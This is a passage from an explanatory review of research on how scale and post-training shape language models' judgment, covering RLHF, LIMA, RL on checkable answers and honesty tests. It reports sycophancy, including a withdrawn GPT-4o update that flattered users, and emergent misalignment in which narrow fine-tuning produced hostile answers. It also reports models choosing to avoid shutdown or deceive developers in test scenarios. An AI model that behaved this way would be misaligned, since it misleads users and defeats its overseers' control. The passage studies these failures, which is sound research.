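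As language models scaled up, the gap between their predictions for American English and other varieties did not always narrow. It shrank slightly for Canadian text, stayed about the same for Singaporean text, and grew for Nigerian and Sri Lankan text, although predictions improved for all of them. Countries with more English speakers online when researchers collected the sample texts tended to do better, with a correlation above 0.8. Adding only parameters changed the gaps, while adding only training text lowered the error for every country and left the gaps as they were. Average scores may therefore overstate how much a larger model has improved for people who ask for advice in an underrepresented variety of English.

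### Predicting what people think and do

Good judgment often requires anticipating other people. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested the 85 models in this collection that were trained on DCLM text. The models predicted how different groups would answer the World Values Survey, what participants would choose in psychology experiments, and how individuals' answers to a long-running American survey would change. Loss fell steadily as computation increased on all three tasks, and computation explained 85% to 97% of the differences between models.

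They then tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters to see whether models with greater general ability also simulate opinion more accurately. Scores on ordinary benchmarks explained 60% of the variation between models in accuracy for Canadian opinion, but only 6% for Pakistani opinion. The link was generally stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in the training text.

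Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the psychology experiments. In one, participants chose between options with related rewards, so learning about one option gave clues about the others, and more computation brought the models no closer to the participants' choices. Results were also weak in experiments on risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble. The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on data from such experiments, but on four of the five hardest, the larger models still did not do significantly better than the smaller ones.

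Whether a model should match these human tendencies depends on its use. A researcher testing a survey or experiment on simulated people needs the model to reproduce people's biases as well as their sensible choices. Someone asking how to invest their savings probably wants a model that can predict when people will panic but whose advice doesn't reflect that panic. So a model's failure to match human risk aversion doesn't show whether its judgment is good or poor. The model may be making different mistakes, and avoiding a gamble is often sensible for someone who can't afford to lose.

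These tests are designed to reward imitation. If most people in a group hold a false or cruel opinion, the best simulation gives that opinion a high probability. A model that improves on the World Values Survey therefore represents people's values more accurately, but the improvement doesn't show whether it would choose well among them. Ziems and colleagues used only base models and multiple-choice answers, so their results may not apply to assistants that give advice in conversation.

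### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is easier to recognise when a question has no correct answer. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic designed tests in which a user states a view and then asks for the model's opinion on philosophy, politics or research on language. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that, on these tests, agreement with the user increased by 19.8% between Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Agreement also increased with size in the instruction-tuned versions, which agreed with users more than the base models did.

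A base model can behave this way just by predicting text. If a document begins with someone describing their politics, the opinions that follow will usually fit that description, and a larger model is better at using such clues. This becomes a fault when a user wants independent advice and gets a better-written version of their own opinion. Post-training that rewards responses people approve of also pushes a model toward agreement.

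Held and colleagues used other tests by Perez and colleagues to measure how much probability their base models gave to statements expressing risky attitudes. Statements in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with scale. Statements about scheming or resisting correction stayed about as likely or became less likely, so scale does not increase every undesirable tendency. These comparisons are later and better controlled than the PaLM results, though they measure different attitudes. Agreeing with a written statement is also weak evidence of what a model would do if it could act.

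### Forecasts, moral choices and wise advice

A forecast is a strong test of judgment because a persuasive explanation can't change what happens. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, however thoughtfully they describe both sides, while someone who gives 90% to a set of events, 90% of which happen, averages 0.09.

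Ziems and colleagues tested forecasting with a survey that questioned the same Americans six times between 1986 and 2019. Models read a person's earlier answers and predicted an answer from 2019. The most accurate model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. Both figures are long extrapolations from small models, but they suggest that scale improves this kind of forecasting much more slowly than it improves most simulations of opinion. Some of the correct predictions may also just repeat earlier answers, since many people's circumstances change little between surveys.

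Forecasting competitions about world events test judgment more broadly, but they rarely isolate the effect of model size, because an entrant can combine several models, search the news and average many attempts. If such a system beats skilled people, it has shown real forecasting ability, because it could not have copied answers that did not yet exist. To find out how much of that ability comes from scale, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same news and procedure.

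No outcome settles who was right about a moral choice. A test can compare a model's answer with the majority view, with experts' ratings or with a principle chosen in advance. Comparing it with the majority view is close to an opinion survey, so a model can pass by imitation alone. Expert ratings can reward more careful reasoning, but a model trained on a lot of writing about ethics may list the considerations experts look for without using them to reach its answer. A stricter test would check whether the model's decisions stay the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the names of the people involved.

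Tests of wise reasoning should also check whether advice changes when something important does. Johnson and colleagues' example of the cardiologist who consults a junior colleague could be split into two cases, one where the colleague has treated the patient for years and one where the colleague has never met the patient. A model that recommends asking the colleague in both cases, for the same reasons, is repeating good advice regardless of whether it applies.

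## How much of a model's judgment comes from training after pretraining?

Post-training gives a model one default way of answering. Without it, the kind of writer the model imitates depends largely on the prompt. Post-training can do more than a hundredfold increase in size to change how useful people find a model, but researchers disagree about whether it adds ability or mostly brings out ability the model gained in pretraining. The pretraining text still influences the finished assistant, and post-training introduces faults of its own.

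### What each kind of post-training rewards

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. This is still imitation, but of a small, chosen group of writers. If those writers share a mistake, the training rewards the model for copying it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from human feedback, it measures approval. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually gives each answer a number r, fitted so that

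P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the rewards for the two answers differ by 0.41. Truth affects the reward only when the people comparing the answers notice and care about it.

For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the reward model. The model typically receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a mathematics problem is exactly right, or if its program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites these checkable rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

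Under this rule, a popular misconception earns no reward as long as the answer key is right. Pretraining has no such safeguard. But *SARL* (2026) points out that the method depends on tasks with an objective answer, which limits its use where the truth is ambiguous. The method is therefore much better suited to teaching a model to tell true from false than to teaching it to choose well when no rule settles the matter.

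### A small model that people preferred to a large one

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. Instruction tuning used about 13,000 prompts, reward model training 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000.

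Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs and GPT-3 in 41%.

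The comparison at equal size is more informative because it isolates the effect of post-training. The small model's result shows that having more than 100 times as many parameters had not made GPT-3 good at doing what people asked. It doesn't show that the small model knew as much or reasoned as well as GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and people who ask a question usually prefer a plain answer to a fluent continuation.

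Matching people's preferences is also not the same as being wise. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. The model still sometimes accepted false premises in questions and gave long, hedging answers to simple ones. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

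### What a thousand examples can teach

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. People compared its answers with other models' on 300 prompts and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

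"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for post-training.

The claim goes further than the evidence supports. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. A general preference between answers is also weak evidence of whether a model could learn to solve harder problems. LIMA responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent, so it had not learned much restraint from the 13 examples of refusals in its training data.

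The quality of the examples mattered at this stage. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the answers raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6, while adding more examples of the same kind did little. The researchers also had to pick Reddit posts by hand because highly upvoted answers were often jokes or trolling.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that experiments like LIMA show only that light methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", so its supporters have offered quite different kinds of evidence and its critics have been able to exploit the gaps. Mathematics allows a sharper test because its answers are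 either right or wrong.

### Does the base model already have the solution?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models trained on checkable answers can solve problems that their base models can't. They gave each model many tries at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k tries. A small chance of success on each try adds up over many tries, as with the repeated continuations in the toxicity tests.

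Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of tries and another on 1%, and reinforcement learning changes those rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single try rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 tries, though, the base model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model could never solve the second.

The researchers found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

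Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, they found that a distilled model, which learns from solutions written by a stronger model, stayed well ahead of its base model however many tries the two were given.

One objection is that a model given 256 tries can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that scores can therefore mislead when k, the number of tries, is large, and proposes counting a problem as solved only if a set share of the tries succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another model to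 check the reasoning, and reports that flawed solutions with correct final answers inflate ordinary pass@k.

Guessing can't explain everything, because the base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25.

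Even if they are right, making good answers more likely improves a model's judgment. A model that produces the right answer once in 256 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Picking it out requires telling true from false, which is part of the working definition.

### When reinforcement learning goes further

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to settle the dispute by controlling all of the models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic problems that took two to ten steps. They counted a solution as correct only if both the steps and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

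Reinforcement learning didn't help the models solve more problems of ten steps or fewer within 128 tries. But training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the range of pretraining, let them solve longer problems that the base model couldn't. Training on much harder problems worked less well. This could explain the conflicting results, since ordinary mathematics and programming tests use kinds of problems that are already common in pretraining data.

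The models also needed to see some examples of a problem's setting during pretraining. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data came from a new setting, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it. With 1%, it succeeded, even on the longest problems. These experiments used tiny models and artificial problems, so they can't establish where the thresholds lie for a commercial system.

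In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied what changes during this process. They taught three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic. One learned only to work forwards from the start, one learned only to work backwards from the result, and one learned both methods but at first chose between them at random. Each method suited one of two kinds of puzzle. All three versions scored about 80% on easy puzzles.

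After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it had learned which method suited each puzzle. The researchers saw no new methods appear. Matching a method to a problem is a modest form of judgment. The model learned it here from rewards, but only because its earlier training had supplied both methods.

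Reinforcement learning struggles to find something entirely new because of how it uses rewards. A common version compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, so no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found problems at the edge of each model's ability and, before each of three rounds of training, showed the model about 20 solutions written by a teacher model. The share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied the missing ideas, the result fits Yue and colleagues' distinction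 between reinforcement learning and distillation as much as it counters their pessimism.

Training after pretraining may also teach models to combine skills they already have, though the results conflict. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models could then solve problems with more numbers than those in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, likewise report that models learned new skills by combining old ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

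Differences in the training tasks may explain part of this disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks. Giving advice requires several skills at once, such as checking a claim, judging its source and admitting doubt, so training each skill separately may not produce good advice.

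### Why reasoning makes models choose honesty more often

Models can also use more computation when they answer by writing out their reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects honesty. In one of its dilemmas, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model must recommend either telling the truth or accepting the praise.

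The researchers tested open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When the open models had to choose immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though this preference weakened as honesty required them to give up more. Writing one to 64 sentences of reasoning first made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

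The models' reasoning is only weak evidence that they thought their way to a better answer. The researchers removed the final decision from a set of reasoning texts and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Its predictions were right for about 97% of the texts that led to honest recommendations, but for only about 53% of those that led to deceptive ones, where chance would give 50%. Many of the texts were balanced lists of pros and cons, and a recommendation to deceive could follow without any visible reason.

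Yuan and colleagues propose that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones inside the model, so almost any disturbance tends to push it back to honesty. Rewording the dilemma, generating another answer and adding random noise to the model's internal activity each reversed dishonest recommendations more often than honest ones. Some of this difference may reflect how common honest answers were. If a model drew a fresh answer each time and chose honesty 80% of the time, 80% of its dishonest answers would flip but only 20% of its honest ones. The researchers also compared the model's internal states directly, and the dishonest ones seemed to occupy narrower regions, which the frequency of honest answers wouldn't explain.

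The models recommended an action to someone else, so the study doesn't measure what they themselves would do under pressure. All of them had gone through post-training, and Yuan and colleagues leave open whether instruction tuning created the honest default.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

Post-training can also bring out unintended bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. The effect of training on the same code therefore depended on what the code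 implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025). They compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern that the training had strengthened. In pretraining text, the same pattern was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned one. This fits the earlier evidence that base models represent different kinds of writer. The model had learned to represent such characters during pretraining, and a narrow set of examples made it behave like them by default.

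Later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training as well, so the danger isn't limited to deliberately bad examples.

### What models read about AI

If pretraining supplies the characters, then stories about AI may influence which one an AI assistant resembles. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

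They then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. They had written synthetic documents to match only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents (%) | Scenarios without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
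| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it extended to scenarios that no document covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so both 45% and 51% are close to chance, and the added stories made no difference in the second column. But removing discussion of AI lowered the rates, which suggests that ordinary web text has some bad influence.

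Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text (9% of the time compared with 34%). The model pretrained on stories of bad AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Similarly, the model trained partly on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model after preference training.

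Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without restarting base-model training. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of that training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The added text lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points and didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

The experiment tested small models on one-off choices between two written options. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which is now common, and couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining runs. More extensive post-training might reduce the differences. Still, the experiment is good evidence that developers can't assume post-training alone determines how a model behaves.

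### The faults that rewards introduce

Rewards for approval can turn a slight human preference into a fixed habit. Developers often include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has strength β, training that fully optimises the reward gives

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time, so that its reward is 0.41 higher, and the model originally gave the two answers equally often. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give the flattering answer about 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature similarly turns a small majority into an almost certain answer.

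OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A trial that measures whether people like a model's answers is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

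Post-training can also make a model's confidence less accurate, so one method for improving calibration uses the base model's confidence. Rewarding correct answers, even checkable ones, can also reinforce bad reasoning that led to them. In the arithmetic experiments, Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced this problem by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. This requires someone to know the correct steps, which is rarely possible for a difficult personal or political decision.
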